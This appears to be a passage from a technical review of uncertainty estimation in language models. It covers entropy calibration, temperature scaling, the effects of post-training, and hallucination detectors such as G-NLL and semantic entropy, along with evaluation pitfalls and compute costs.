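If α is close to 1, this chance barely falls with more data, because there are always new rare words. If α is 1.5, ten times as much data cuts it by a factor of 2.2. Cao and colleagues measured α at 0.92 for Wikipedia, 1.11 for stories and 1.5 for code. For these values, the formula predicts exponents of 0.09, −0.10 and −0.33. The measured exponents are close to these predictions, but they acknowledge that three datasets are too few to establish the relationship.

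If entropy rises with position, a fixed entropy threshold that works for the first hundred tokens will flag more and more tokens later on, even if the claims are no less reliable. Very high entropy does indicate incoherent text. Excerpts that Qwen2.5-14B generated with an average of 5 nats or more per token were mostly nonsense, while those at about 2.5 nats were readable. But low entropy did not guarantee accuracy. An excerpt about a Japanese battleship wrongly put the outbreak of the Second World War in 1941, at only 0.82 nats.

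Lowering the temperature counteracts the drift. Cao and colleagues tried temperatures from 0.95 down to 0.8, and each reduction lowered the entropy of generated text but raised the log loss on human text. They treat the higher log loss as a loss of diversity, because the model gives less probability to some of what people write. The temperature at which entropy matched log loss was similar for small and large models.

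In theory, a model can avoid this trade-off. Braverman and colleagues prove that applying a temperature to the probabilities of whole texts, instead of single tokens, can match entropy to log loss without raising the log loss. Suppose a model gives 0.5 to a first token A with only one possible continuation, and 0.5 to a first token B with 100 equally likely ones. The one text that starts with A has a probability of 0.5, and each text that starts with B has 0.005. A temperature applied to each token leaves the first choice at 50/50. A whole-text temperature of 0.5 squares the probability of each text and rescales the results to sum to 1, which raises the probability of A to 99 per cent.

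Nobody can do the rescaling for real text, because it requires a sum over every possible text. Cao and colleagues approximate it by penalizing each candidate token according to the expected entropy of what might follow. They prove that this works if another model can predict the future entropy accurately. But the method needs a separate predictor for each token in the vocabulary at each step, and they describe it as impractical.

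### Whether confidence in a meaning matches accuracy

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 tests of semantic calibration on Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and OpenMathInstruct, and two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and SimpleQA. Each prompt contained five example questions with answers in the desired style. The style was a word or phrase, a full sentence or, for mathematics only, a chain of thought, in which the model writes out its reasoning before the answer. They drew 50 samples per question at a temperature of 1. Another language model extracted the answers for factual questions and full-sentence responses, and grouped the factual answers by meaning.

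Base models, including those with fewer than a billion parameters, were well calibrated in nearly all the tests with short answers or full sentences. More accurate models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones. A small model answers fewer questions correctly, but its samples also differ from one another more often.

This result is surprising because training rewards the prediction of tokens and does not directly score the meaning of an answer. Nakkiran and colleagues suggest that it occurs when a model can estimate from the question alone how likely it is to give each answer. To correct overconfidence in the answer "Paris", a model has to start adjusting its probabilities at the first token, before the wording is determined, so it needs some internal estimate of how likely it is to end up giving that answer. This estimate is probably easy to make for a question about a capital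 city, but for a problem that takes twenty lines of calculation, the model may not have one until it has done the calculation.

Nakkiran and colleagues tested this by training a small add-on for each of five Qwen2.5 base models to predict, directly from a GSM8K question, the distribution of the model's own final answers. The model was well calibrated where the add-on's predictions had a low KL divergence from the actual distribution. Divergence was high only for chain-of-thought responses and the smallest model's full-sentence answers, so much of the correlation reflects the difference between response styles. The explanation also assumes that training finds every easily learned correction, and they have only partial theoretical support for that assumption.

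Chain of thought broke calibration on mathematics, often by making models underconfident. On GSM8K, a base model's most common answer was almost always right, yet its share of the samples was well below 100 per cent. For example, if the right answer gets 60 per cent of the samples on every question, majority voting is always correct but the confidence is only 0.6. Post-trained models with chain of thought were also underconfident on GSM8K but overconfident on the harder OpenMathInstruct problems.

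Without chain of thought, many post-trained models were overconfident. The cleanest comparison is between three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, one tuned on example responses, and one tuned further by direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour preferred responses over rejected ones. The DPO version was much worse calibrated than the other two, which had trained only on log loss. This supports the theory, but DPO isn't reinforcement learning in the usual sense. The evidence on reinforcement learning itself comes from publicly released models that differ from their base models in several ways.

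The theory also applies only to questions that resemble the training text. Nakkiran and colleagues would not expect good calibration on TruthfulQA, for example, because its questions target common misconceptions. The wording of a question can also matter. In *Mapping from Meaning*, Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) sample answers across paraphrases of a question, such as "Who succeeded Arthur Balfour as Prime Minister of Britain?", instead of repeating one wording. They report better calibration, but they use AUROC, which measures how well uncertainty separates right answers from wrong ones rather than calibration itself.

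### What post-training does to entropy

Base models generate text with too much entropy. Cao and colleagues found that instruction tuning generally reduced this entropy and raised log loss on human text, much as lowering the temperature does. In the Qwen2.5 family, the effect grew with model size, and the largest tuned models had too little entropy. Lower entropy helps explain how chatbots can write long, coherent answers even though their base models drift. In Llama 3, however, tuning seemed to make entropy calibration worse, which Cao and colleagues suspect was due to a fault in the tokenizer's configuration.

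Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers narrows the model's predictions further. In a common form of this training, the model generates several responses to each problem, and those that score above the group's average are reinforced. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) notes that studies of this kind of training consistently report a rapid fall in entropy. According to *STARE* (2026), the responses to a problem become nearly alike as entropy falls, and sampling at a higher temperature only delays this convergence.

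*SCARL* (2026) cites an explanation by Cui and colleagues that depends on two quantities, a token's log-probability and its advantage, meaning how much better than average the result is when the model chooses it. If a small update adds η times the advantage A to each token's logit, the change in entropy is approximately

ΔH ≈ −η · Cov(log p, A)

Suppose a model assigns probability 0.8 to a token that leads to the right answer and 0.2 to one that doesn't. The likelier token has the higher advantage, so the covariance between probability and advantage is positive and entropy falls. If the less likely token were the right one, entropy would rise at first. A capable model already favours the right token more often than not, so training usually lowers its entropy.

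A model's output distribution can narrow without the model having learned more. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) points out that average entropy can fall because the model makes fewer errors, uses less redundant wording or loses alternative correct solutions. For example, a tuned model might answer "London" every time someone asks for a UK city, with entropy close to zero, although its knowledge of UK cities is unchanged.

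An entropy threshold tuned on one model will therefore probably not suit the model's successor. If post-training sharpens predictions as much as a temperature of 0.5 would, the entropy of the 0.6/0.3/0.1 example falls from 0.90 to 0.59 nats. A threshold of 0.8 would then no longer flag it, even if the model learned nothing about the question in post-training. A threshold on KL(p‖u) has the same problem. These conclusions are inferred from the fall in entropy, not from an experiment on thresholds.

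Engineers who switch models can rarely look up how well calibrated the new one is. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports on recent models from nine families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and none included calibration results. The 2023 report on GPT-4 did include them, and showed that training on human feedback made calibration worse.

### Temperature scaling and its limits

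The standard fix for overconfidence is temperature scaling. An engineer collects questions with known answers, divides the model's logits by a temperature τ and chooses the τ that gives the lowest log loss. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.9 to its top answer on each of a set of yes/no questions but is right only 75 per cent of the time. The best τ is 2, which halves the difference between the two logits from 2.20 to 1.10 and lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.75. The top answer stays the same, so accuracy does not change.

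A temperature that suits one kind of question may not suit another. In *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this on multiple-choice questions with four models that were overconfident after training on human preferences. They also tested their own method, CALM, which changes the model itself. The table gives the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across bins of answers grouped by confidence. "Other data" means the temperature was fitted, or the model trained, on a general set of instructions and responses.

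| Model | No repair | Temperature from other data | Temperature from similar questions | CALM, other data | Accuracy before and after CALM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.178 | 0.251 | 0.022 | 0.105 | 66.8, 64.5 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.058 | 0.095 | 0.029 | 0.038 | 44.7, 45.0 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.112 | 0.061 | 0.059 | 0.088 | 59.7, 59.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.335 | 0.274 | 0.056 | 0.082 | 59.8, 51.6 |

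Fitting the temperature on similar questions gave a calibration error below 0.06 for all four models, but fitting it on other data left Llama and Vicuna worse calibrated than without correction.

CALM is a bilevel method, meaning it solves one optimization problem inside another. The inner problem trains the model to answer correctly. The outer one adjusts a scale and a shift for each token's logit to raise the entropy of predictions on held-out prompts, which need no correct answers. When trained on other data, CALM reduced the calibration error of all four models, but Mistral's accuracy fell by 8 points. The results for Llama and Mistral also varied noticeably between training runs. When similar questions were available for training, simple temperature scaling gave a lower calibration error than CALM on every model (0.022 against 0.175 for Llama).

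Jin and colleagues also tested CALM on free-form answers, training on one set of factual questions and testing on another. It reduced the average semantic calibration error from 0.085 to 0.067, though OLMo's error barely changed. CALM's outer objective always favours more entropy, so the method suits overconfident models but seems a poor match for underconfident ones, such as base models using chain of thought on GSM8K.

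Confidence may not separate right answers from wrong ones even when the calibration error is low or the temperature is well chosen. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that reporting the model's overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer can push the expected calibration error towards zero. Temperature scaling preserves whatever information the confidence ranking contains but adds hardly any. On yes/no questions, for example, a temperature (τ) of 2 turns confidences of 0.99, 0.9 and 0.6 into 0.91, 0.75 and 0.55, which leaves their order and therefore the AUROC unchanged.

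With more than two options, applying the same temperature to every prediction can occasionally change which of two predictions has the higher confidence. When τ is 2, a top token with probability 0.9 and forty alternatives at 0.0025 each falls to 0.32, while a top token with probability 0.88 and a single alternative falls only to 0.73. Four answer letters don't include a long list of unlikely alternatives, so most reversals should involve answers whose confidences were already close.

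Temperature scaling does not reduce the log loss of a model that assigns "yes" a probability of 0.7 on every yes/no question when 70% of the correct answers are "yes". The loss is already lowest at a temperature of 1, and the remaining 0.61 nats are there because the model gives the same probability whether the correct answer is "yes" or "no".

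## Detecting wrong answers from token-level signals

Entropy and surprisal are measured at one token position at a time, but a user needs to know whether the whole answer is right. A detector therefore has to combine the values for many tokens into one score, and how it combines them can matter as much as which signal it uses.

### From token entropies to a score for the answer

The chain rule of probability connects the two levels. If Hₜ is the token entropy at position t, the entropy over whole answers is

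H(answer) = Σₜ E[Hₜ]

The expectation averages over everything the model might have written before position t, whereas one generation follows only one path. Suppose the first token is A or B with equal probability, A has one possible continuation, and B has 100 equally likely ones. The entropy over answers is 0.69 + ½ × 4.61 = 3.00 nats. The token entropies add up to 0.69 in a generation that starts with A and to 5.30 in one that starts with B. The average of these sums over many random samples approaches 3.00, but the sum from any single generation is off by about 2.3 nats.

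Most detectors still use a single generated sequence, but they summarize it in different ways. For example, the answer "The bridge over the river opened to traffic in 1912" has ten tokens if each word and the year count as one token each. One model gives each of the nine words a probability of 0.99, with one alternative at 0.01, but splits the probability for the year among four candidates at 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Another model gives the year 0.99 but each of the nine words only 0.9, with one alternative at 0.1.

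| Rule | Doubtful date | Free wording, certain date |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of token entropies | 1.78 | 2.98 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Maximum token entropy | 1.28 | 0.33 |
| Mean over the first five tokens | 0.06 | 0.33 |
| Entropy of the date only | 1.28 | 0.06 |
| Total surprisal of the greedy answer | 1.01 | 0.96 |

The mean averages the doubtful date with nine easy words, so the answer that may well be wrong scores as more certain than the one that is probably right. The maximum and the date-only score rank the two answers correctly. An average over early tokens leaves out the date, which comes later. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* includes such a score, computed over the first 20 tokens. This kind of score makes more sense when the opening of a response determines the approach.

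The maximum becomes less reliable as answers get longer, because a longer answer is more likely to contain a harmless spike in entropy. If one token in a hundred has such a spike, a 10-token answer has about a 10 per cent chance of containing one, and a 500-token answer has about a 99 per cent chance. Scoring only the answer tokens avoids this, but the program must identify which tokens state the answer, which is easy for a multiple-choice letter but hard for a biography. Even then, the final number in a long calculation may have almost no entropy when it is wrong, because the model is copying it from the line above.

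### The surprisal of the greedy answer

The last row of the table is a measure that Aichberger and colleagues call G-NLL, for greedy negative log-likelihood:

G-NLL = −Σₜ log max p(yₜ | earlier tokens)

Scoring rules, which grade a probabilistic prediction against what happened, lead to different measures of uncertainty. The logarithmic score leads to the entropy over whole answers, which takes many samples to estimate. The zero-one score considers only the most likely answer, y*, and leads to an uncertainty of 1 − p(y*). Using −log p(y*) instead ranks answers in the same order, and greedy decoding approximates y*.

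Greedy decoding can miss the most likely answer. For example, the first token might be A with probability 0.6, followed by ten equally likely continuations, or B with probability 0.4, followed by only one. Greedy decoding then chooses A and produces an answer with probability 0.06, although the answer starting with B has probability 0.4. G-NLL can therefore overstate the surprisal of the most likely answer but never understate it. Aichberger and colleagues measured this error on 2,000 artificial distributions small enough to compute exactly, with a vocabulary of 20 tokens and answers four tokens long. Greedy decoding usually came close to the true value, while sampled estimates of entropy varied substantially even with several samples.

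They then tested six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on trivia, elementary mathematics and questions from Google searches. G-NLL had an average AUROC of 0.721, compared with 0.677 for entropy over ten sampled answers and 0.707 for the best version of semantic entropy, also with ten samples. G-NLL's advantage was mostly in short answers. For the instruction-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama, with another language model judging correctness, its AUROC was 0.722 when the model answered in a phrase and 0.615 when it answered in a sentence. The bridge example suggests that this is because uncertainty about wording obscures uncertainty about the answer. If the whole answer is "1912", G-NLL is 0.92 for the doubtful date and 0.01 for the certain one, but a full sentence almost removes that difference.

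Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Probabilities Are All You Need*, argue that one answer is too little to go on. They generate ten, keep the K answers whose probabilities exceed a threshold, and compute

−log p_K − Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ / p_K)

where p₁ to p_K are the retained probabilities in descending order. This is the lowest entropy that the full distribution could have, given that no remaining answer is more likely than p_K. With K = 1 it reduces to the surprisal of the most likely answer. Over five older models and three sets of questions, the method had an average AUROC of 0.739, against 0.715 for the top answer's surprisal. But Nguyen and colleagues tuned the threshold on about 100 labelled examples for each pair of model and dataset. Since a high threshold gives the simpler measure, tuning could hardly make the result much worse.

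### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy ignores differences in wording. Farquhar, Kossen, Kuhn and Gal presented the method in *Nature* in 2024, building on a version that three of them had published in 2023. It has three steps, which are easiest to follow with the bridge example.

1. Sample several answers to the same question. Suppose ten samples contain "1912" four times, "It opened in 1912" twice, "1913" three times and "1920" once.
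2. Group answers with the same meaning. The usual test relies on a natural language inference (NLI) model, which judges whether one statement follows from another. Two answers belong together if each follows from the other. This leaves groups of six, three and one.
3. Compute the entropy of the groups. For shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 it is 0.90 nats. Without grouping, the four different strings would have an entropy of 1.28 nats, so 0.38 nats came from wording.

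This version, which uses only counts, is called discrete semantic entropy. Another version weights each group by the probabilities of its answers. Both versions give a score of zero when every sample contains the same mistake, and a high score for the request for a UK city, where the different answers are all correct.

A small number of samples also makes the estimate noisy. If a model gives one answer a probability of 0.9, ten samples will all agree about 35 per cent of the time, making the model look completely certain. Fadeeva, Goloburda and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Throw Away Your Beams*, found that among ten samples of short trivia answers, 30 to 50 per cent repeated an earlier sample. They propose replacing random sampling with beam search, which keeps the most likely partial answers at each step and ends with several distinct candidates. Each candidate then counts in proportion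 to its probability.

Ignoring everything outside the beam introduces a bias, but Fadeeva and colleagues prove that their similarity measure still has a lower total error than with M random samples if the candidates' combined probability exceeds 1 − 1/(2√M), which is 0.842 for ten candidates. Only 22.7 per cent of their trivia questions met this condition, but the error can be lower even when it isn't met, and they report improvements across six sets of questions.

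Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, locate the main weakness in the grouping step. They argue that NLI models test the wrong relation, because entailment depends on how much information each answer contains, while the detector only has to check whether two answers give the same fact in reply to the question. In their tests, an NLI model gave an average similarity of only 0.29 to pairs of correct answers with different lengths, such as "It is Paris" and a full sentence naming Paris as the capital of France. General-purpose sentence encoders made the opposite mistake, giving 0.91 to pairs in which only the key fact differed.

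Hoche and colleagues trained an encoder for this comparison. They sampled answers from Llama-3.1-8B, used another model to label them right or wrong, and trained the encoder to place two right answers to a question close together and a wrong one further away. The encoder takes each answer together with the question as input. They then added it to existing methods and tested them on 18 pairs of models and datasets, half of them with questions about images. The average AUROC of semantic entropy rose from 0.610 to 0.726. Methods that use graded similarities instead of groups reached about 0.76.

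The gain varied widely. Semantic entropy's score rose from 0.577 to 0.840 on TriviaQA, but only from 0.637 to 0.666 on one set of image questions. The encoder also learned from answers marked right or wrong, which ordinary semantic entropy does not use, although none of the training questions came from the test datasets. Hoche and colleagues report that the encoder also groups identical false answers together, as expected if it has learned whether answers are equivalent rather than whether they are true.

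### Single generations against repeated sampling

The same encoder can improve mean token entropy. Hoche and colleagues weight each token's entropy by the length of the vector the encoder assigns to that token, which should make a date count for more than "the" or "opened". With a single generation, average AUROC rose from 0.640 to 0.678. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, it fell from 0.738 to 0.699, so the tokens that matter do not always get the larger weights.

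Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, try to recover what the mean discards by combining it with the maximum. They pool token entropies from a reference set of answers and define F(h) as the share of them that are at most h. Their calibrated entropy score is

CES = √(F(mean entropy) × F(maximum entropy))

An answer scores 0.83 if 70 per cent of reference tokens have an entropy below its mean and 98 per cent have an entropy below its maximum. The researchers tested ten models on eight question sets, with 500 responses for each of the 80 combinations. The distribution of token entropies differed significantly between right and wrong answers in 72 combinations. After the researchers subtracted the difference in means, the remaining difference in shape was significant in all 80.

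These differences are small, however, and a test that pools thousands of tokens can detect very small ones. CES also uses little of the distribution's shape, since it takes only the mean and maximum entropy from each answer. Averaged over the eight datasets, its AUROC was 0.665 for Llama-3-8B and 0.678 for GPT-4o-mini, against 0.660 and 0.674 for mean entropy. Even these gains may be overstated, because Villani and colleagues computed the reference distribution and the AUROC on the same responses and compared 44 ways of summarizing the entropies.

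Their comparison with semantic entropy is more informative, and it agrees with the other studies.

| Study | Test | Signal from one answer | Its AUROC | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aichberger and colleagues | 6 models, 3 datasets | G-NLL | 0.721 | 0.690 (0.707 discrete) |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 5 models, 3 datasets | Surprisal of top answer | 0.715 | 0.618 |
| Villani and colleagues | Llama-3-8B, 8 datasets | Mean entropy | 0.660 | 0.637 |
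| Villani and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini, 8 datasets | Mean entropy | 0.674 | 0.578 |
| Hoche and colleagues | 18 model–dataset pairs | Mean entropy | 0.640 | 0.610 (0.726 with trained encoder) |

In all five rows, a score from a single answer did better than semantic entropy with NLI grouping, which also requires several extra generations. Nguyen and colleagues may have disadvantaged semantic entropy by computing it from a diverse form of beam search instead of random samples, but this doesn't apply to the other studies. With the trained encoder, semantic entropy clearly outperforms mean entropy, though the main comparison by Hoche and colleagues doesn't include G-NLL, the strongest competing score on short answers.

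### Locating the false part of an answer

A single score for a whole biography is of limited use when it contains a hundred statements, most of them true. *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?* (Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues, 2025) introduces HalluEntity, a dataset for testing whether uncertainty can identify the false ones. The researchers divided 157 biographies written by ChatGPT into 18,785 short units, such as "March 9, 1941", and labelled each unit using existing fact checks. About 15 per cent were false. They then ran the biographies through 17 other models to get probabilities for every token, and averaged these over each unit.

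With Llama3-8B as the reader, entropy and surprisal each had an AUROC of 0.57. At the threshold with the best balance of precision and recall, entropy flagged roughly three-quarters of the text. It caught 86 per cent of the false units, but only 17 per cent of the units it flagged were false. Larger models rarely did noticeably better.

The best method, Focus, reached 0.78. It scores only names and other keywords, adjusts for how rare each word is, and passes uncertainty from earlier tokens to later ones in proportion to the attention weights between them. Part of its lead comes from ignoring function words, which removes many false alarms. In these biographies, 31 per cent of proper nouns were in false units, against 12 per cent of prepositions and similar words. Focus still raised many false alarms on names, for example on the title of a film in which the actress really had appeared.

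Entropy is therefore less useful for detecting invented names than one might expect. Snel and Oh found high entropy at the first token of hallucinated passages, but true names often begin with an uncertain token too, because many names could come next. Surprisal was also higher at the start of a sentence, where many continuations were still possible, even though only 9 per cent of the first six words were false, compared with 36 per cent of the last six.

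The entropies came from models that did not write the text, so the result is also limited evidence about a model monitoring its own output. The model measuring entropy can be uncertain about a true fact that the model generating the text had learned well.

### Summaries, code and long reasoning

Results vary even more between tasks than between aggregation rules. In *Decoding Uncertainty*, Hashimoto, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2025) tested three chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on four tasks. They used the prediction–rejection ratio, which suits tasks where quality is a matter of degree. It measures how much the average quality of the remaining outputs improves as the most uncertain ones are discarded first. The ratio is 1 if this works as well as discarding the worst outputs first, about 0 if it works no better than discarding them in random order, and negative if it works worse than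 random. The results below are for mean token entropy with greedy decoding.

| Model | Trivia | Translation | Factual consistency of summaries | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B-Chat | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.11 | −0.13 |
| Llama3-8B-RLHF | 0.20 | 0.68 | 0.06 | −0.31 |
| Zephyr-7B | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.03 | −0.35 |

Entropy helped detect errors in trivia and translation, where the question or source text leaves little freedom in the output. It barely helped detect unfaithful summaries, probably because a summary can select and phrase its content in many acceptable ways. For code it was misleading, because programs with lower entropy were more likely to fail.

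The decoding method also affected accuracy, mainly by lowering it. Contrastive search, which discourages repetition, raised the average ratio by about 0.01 over greedy decoding. Beam search lowered it from 0.22 to 0.04 for Llama3-8B-RLHF. Hashimoto and colleagues scored the answer that beam search produced, whereas Fadeeva and colleagues use beam search to find alternatives to compare with the answer, so the two findings don't conflict. Contrastive decoding, which penalizes tokens that a weaker model also favours, gave the best average for entropy with Llama-2 (0.27), but with Llama-3 it lowered the average for total surprisal to −0.19.

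For long reasoning, *REWIND* reports an AUROC of 0.746 for mean entropy, while Zhou and colleagues found an average of 0.532. The gap may arise because *REWIND* pooled different questions, whereas Zhou and colleagues compared right and wrong responses to the same question. Entropy may mostly identify hard questions, where the model is more likely to fail, and help little in telling which attempt at a given question succeeded. The models also differ, so this explanation needs a direct test.

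*The Knowing-Saying Gap* studied a failure in which a model continues from an earlier mistake. Its dataset contains 500 arithmetic problems with two to four steps, along with versions in which one earlier step has a wrong result, such as a number that is off by one or ten times too large. Five model variants with 3 to 8 billion parameters continued from the wrong step. The study compared six surface signals, including maximum, mean and early-token entropy, with a probe, which is a simple classifier applied to the model's internal activations.

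The probe detected the planted mistake with an AUROC above 0.98 in every model, and above 0.91 for types of mistake absent from its training data. The best surface signal had an AUROC between 0.574 and 0.694. For one model in its extended reasoning mode, maximum entropy had an AUROC of 0.308, meaning that responses built on a mistake usually had lower maximum entropy than responses built on correct steps.

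Yet the same probe could not predict which mistakes would make the final answer wrong (AUROC 0.47–0.53). Its training helps explain this, because it learned to recognize planted mistakes and every response in this comparison contained one. Classifiers trained on right and wrong answers, such as those of van Dijk and of Fonseca and colleagues, predict errors much better. The experiment shows that a model's activations can contain information that doesn't appear in its token entropies, but a detector still has to be trained on the specific outcome its user wants to predict.

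### Answer length and unreliable labels

All these AUROCs depend on how a person or program marks the answers. Many studies mark them automatically by word overlap with a reference answer. Under ROUGE-L, a common overlap score, the ten-word answer about the bridge shares one word with the reference "1912", so precision is 1/10, recall is 1, and the F1 score that combines them is 0.18. Nguyen and colleagues required a score above 0.3, so they would mark this correct answer wrong. The answer "in 1912" would score 0.67 and pass.

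Random marking errors do limited harm. If half the answers are correct and the marker misjudges a random tenth of all answers, an AUROC of 0.80 falls to 0.74, and other methods' scores shrink toward 0.5 in the same way. Errors that depend on length are more serious, because many uncertainty scores also depend on length. If half of all answers are long, and half of the long answers and half of the short ones are correct, a detector that only reports length has a true AUROC of 0.5. If the marker judges the short answers correctly but labels every long answer as wrong, that detector's measured AUROC is 0.83.

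Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, prove that any such shared bias distorts AUROC, and show that it affects real comparisons. They compared eight uncertainty methods on four models and four datasets, and the ranking changed depending on which of seven ways they used to mark the answers. Answer length alone was competitive when overlap or embedding similarity determined the labels, but came last when language models judged the answers. Total surprisal is especially vulnerable to length bias because every extra token adds to it.

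Santilli and colleagues had four people mark each of 450 answers to find out which labels to trust. Language-model judges agreed best with the human markers. Overlap scores also depended heavily on the pass mark, and the best pass mark varied with the task and the length of the responses. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) similarly found that all the detectors it tested performed much worse when a judge validated against human ratings replaced word overlap, and that answer length could match some of the complex methods. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) shows that a researcher could raise a chosen method's ranking just by selecting a favourable way to mark answers.

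For short answers from the instruction-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama, the AUROC of G-NLL was 0.838 with labels based on word overlap and 0.722 with labels from a language-model judge. The AUROC of semantic entropy fell from 0.805 to 0.704. Changing the labels shifted each method's AUROC by at least 0.10, while the two methods differed by less than 0.04 under either set of labels. Comparing AUROCs from different papers is therefore unsafe unless the papers marked answers in the same way.

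Language-model judges have biases too. Santilli and colleagues warn that if the same model both judges the answers and contributes to the uncertainty score, its mistakes may make that score look better than it is. They recommend checking a judge against human labels before using it on a new task.

When wrong answers really are longer, as Zhang and colleagues found in mathematics, the influence of length remains even with better labels. Length is a legitimate signal if it predicts errors in the system where it will be used, but it may fail if a change to the model or prompt alters response length. Reporting the AUROC of length beside that of entropy takes almost no extra work and shows how much entropy adds.

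## What each signal costs to compute

If a program reads a signal at every token and each reading needs an extra forward pass, a 1,000-token response takes 2,000 passes instead of 1,000. A single check after the response is complete could use 50 passes and add only 5 per cent. Methods that take a lot of compute, such as semantic entropy, therefore suit finished answers, and any signal that steers generation token by token must take little compute.

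### Counting operations

Llama-3.1-8B has about 8 billion parameters, 32 layers, a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens and hidden states of 4,096 numbers. A forward pass takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 16 billion operations per token. Attention adds about half a million operations for each earlier token, so the total doubles at around 30,000 earlier tokens.

The forward pass produces 128,256 logits whether or not the program computes an uncertainty signal from them. Computing entropy takes about five operations per logit, or about 640,000 in total, which is 0.004 per cent of the operations in the pass. KL(p‖u) takes one more subtraction, and self-certainty requires the average logit. In *Entropy-informed Decoding*, Evans, Ganesh and Ardon (2026) found that computing entropy takes little time compared with a forward pass.

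Reading an intermediate layer takes far more computation because the program has to multiply the hidden state by the output matrix. This matrix has 128,256 × 4,096 entries, about 525 million, so each reading takes about 1 billion operations. Reading all 32 layers takes 34 billion, roughly as many as two forward passes. A linear classifier that works directly on the hidden state doesn't use the matrix and needs only about 8,000 operations.

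The table gives the extra computation for a 1,000-token response, in forward passes of the 8B model. In a short answer probe, the program interrupts the model, asks for its final answer and reads the probabilities of that answer. The count for this probe is based on ten tokens of instruction and ten of answer.

| Signal | Extra passes | Extra memory |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy, KL from uniform, self-certainty | none | almost none |
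| One intermediate layer | 66 | one more distribution |
| All 32 layers | 2,100 | 32 distributions, 16 MB |
| Same model with context removed | 1,000 | a second cache |
| Five perturbed versions | 5,000 | five caches |
| A 70B model reading the same text | 8,750 | its weights and cache |
| One short answer probe | 20 | almost none |
| Ten more sampled answers | 10,000, plus comparisons | ten caches after the prompt |

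Comparing the meanings of ten answers takes up to 90 runs of an NLI model, because there are 45 pairs and each needs a test in both directions. Suppose the NLI model has 400 million parameters and processes 30 tokens per run. The comparisons then take 2.2 trillion operations, more than the 1.6 trillion needed to generate ten answers of ten tokens each, though generation takes most of the computation when the answers are long.

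### Memory, delay and engineering effort

Operation counts can be a poor guide to delay. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022) point out in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* that memory bandwidth often limits generation more than arithmetic does. The weights of an 8B model take 16 GB at 16 bits each. A GPU that reads 3 TB per second needs about 5 milliseconds to read them once. At 500 trillion operations per second, the arithmetic for one token takes 0.03 milliseconds.

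Several signals can use this idle capacity. A program can run the model with and without a document side by side, so each read of the weights serves both runs. It can also wait until the last layer and multiply all 32 hidden states by the output matrix together. TokUR adds noise along only a few directions, so its noisy copies can share the original weights and each apply a small correction. The extra operations then cause little delay for a single user. On a busy server, other users' requests already use this capacity, so the extra operations reduce the number of people it can serve.

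Memory use doesn't shrink in the same way. *PrefillOnly* reports 12 GB of cache per 100,000 tokens, or about 0.12 GB per 1,000. A run without the document can't reuse the cache for any text that came after the document, because those intermediate results depend on the document.

A model has to generate 1,000 tokens one after another, but it can score 1,000 existing tokens in parallel. Checking a finished response with a second model is therefore much faster than running that model alongside generation, although the number of operations is about the same. The system gets the result too late to guide branching, but it can still withhold the answer.

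Some signals take little computation but are awkward to obtain. Fast attention software never stores the full set of attention weights, so using a detector like van Dijk's means modifying that software or running a slower version. Collecting many internal signals, as Fonseca and colleagues do, also slows generation considerably. An engineer who controls the server can compute entropy with only a few lines of code.

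### Reading probabilities through an API

Users of a closed model see only what the provider's interface returns. Sending every probability as a 32-bit number would take about 0.5 MB per token, or 0.5 GB for a 1,000-token response. The 20 most likely tokens and their probabilities take 160 bytes in a compact format and a few hundred as text. A provider could compute the entropy and send it in four bytes, but users can't add this feature themselves.

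According to Evans and colleagues, OpenAI's API returns log-probabilities for at most 20 tokens per position. Some interfaces return only text, but a user can still estimate entropy by sampling the same position repeatedly. For an error of 0.1 nats and a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, the best estimators need on the order of 100,000 samples in the worst case, and the simplest needs over a million. Evans and colleagues use entropy only to choose a small number of branches, and a few samples were accurate enough for that.

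The top 20 probabilities reveal exactly how much probability is missing, which limits how much entropy the missing tokens can hide. If their total probability is δ and the least likely visible token has probability p₂₀, then

−δ log p₂₀ ≤ hidden entropy ≤ δ log((|V| − 20) / δ)

The lower limit holds because no hidden token can have a probability above p₂₀. The upper limit is reached when all hidden tokens are equally likely. If 5 per cent of the probability is unseen and p₂₀ is 0.005, the hidden tokens contribute between 0.26 and 0.74 nats of entropy, so adding 0.50 nats to the visible part gives an error of at most 0.24. The upper limit rises from 0.02 nats with 0.1 per cent unseen to 2.67 nats with 20 per cent unseen.

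Many programs instead rescale the visible probabilities to sum to 1 and compute their entropy. This estimate is always too low and can't exceed log 20, or 3.00 nats. Evans and colleagues accept the underestimate because their method needs only a signal that rises with the true entropy. In a test with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, branching on the top probabilities beat both greedy and top-k decoding, and its accuracy approached the accuracy of branching on the full distribution as the number of visible tokens grew.

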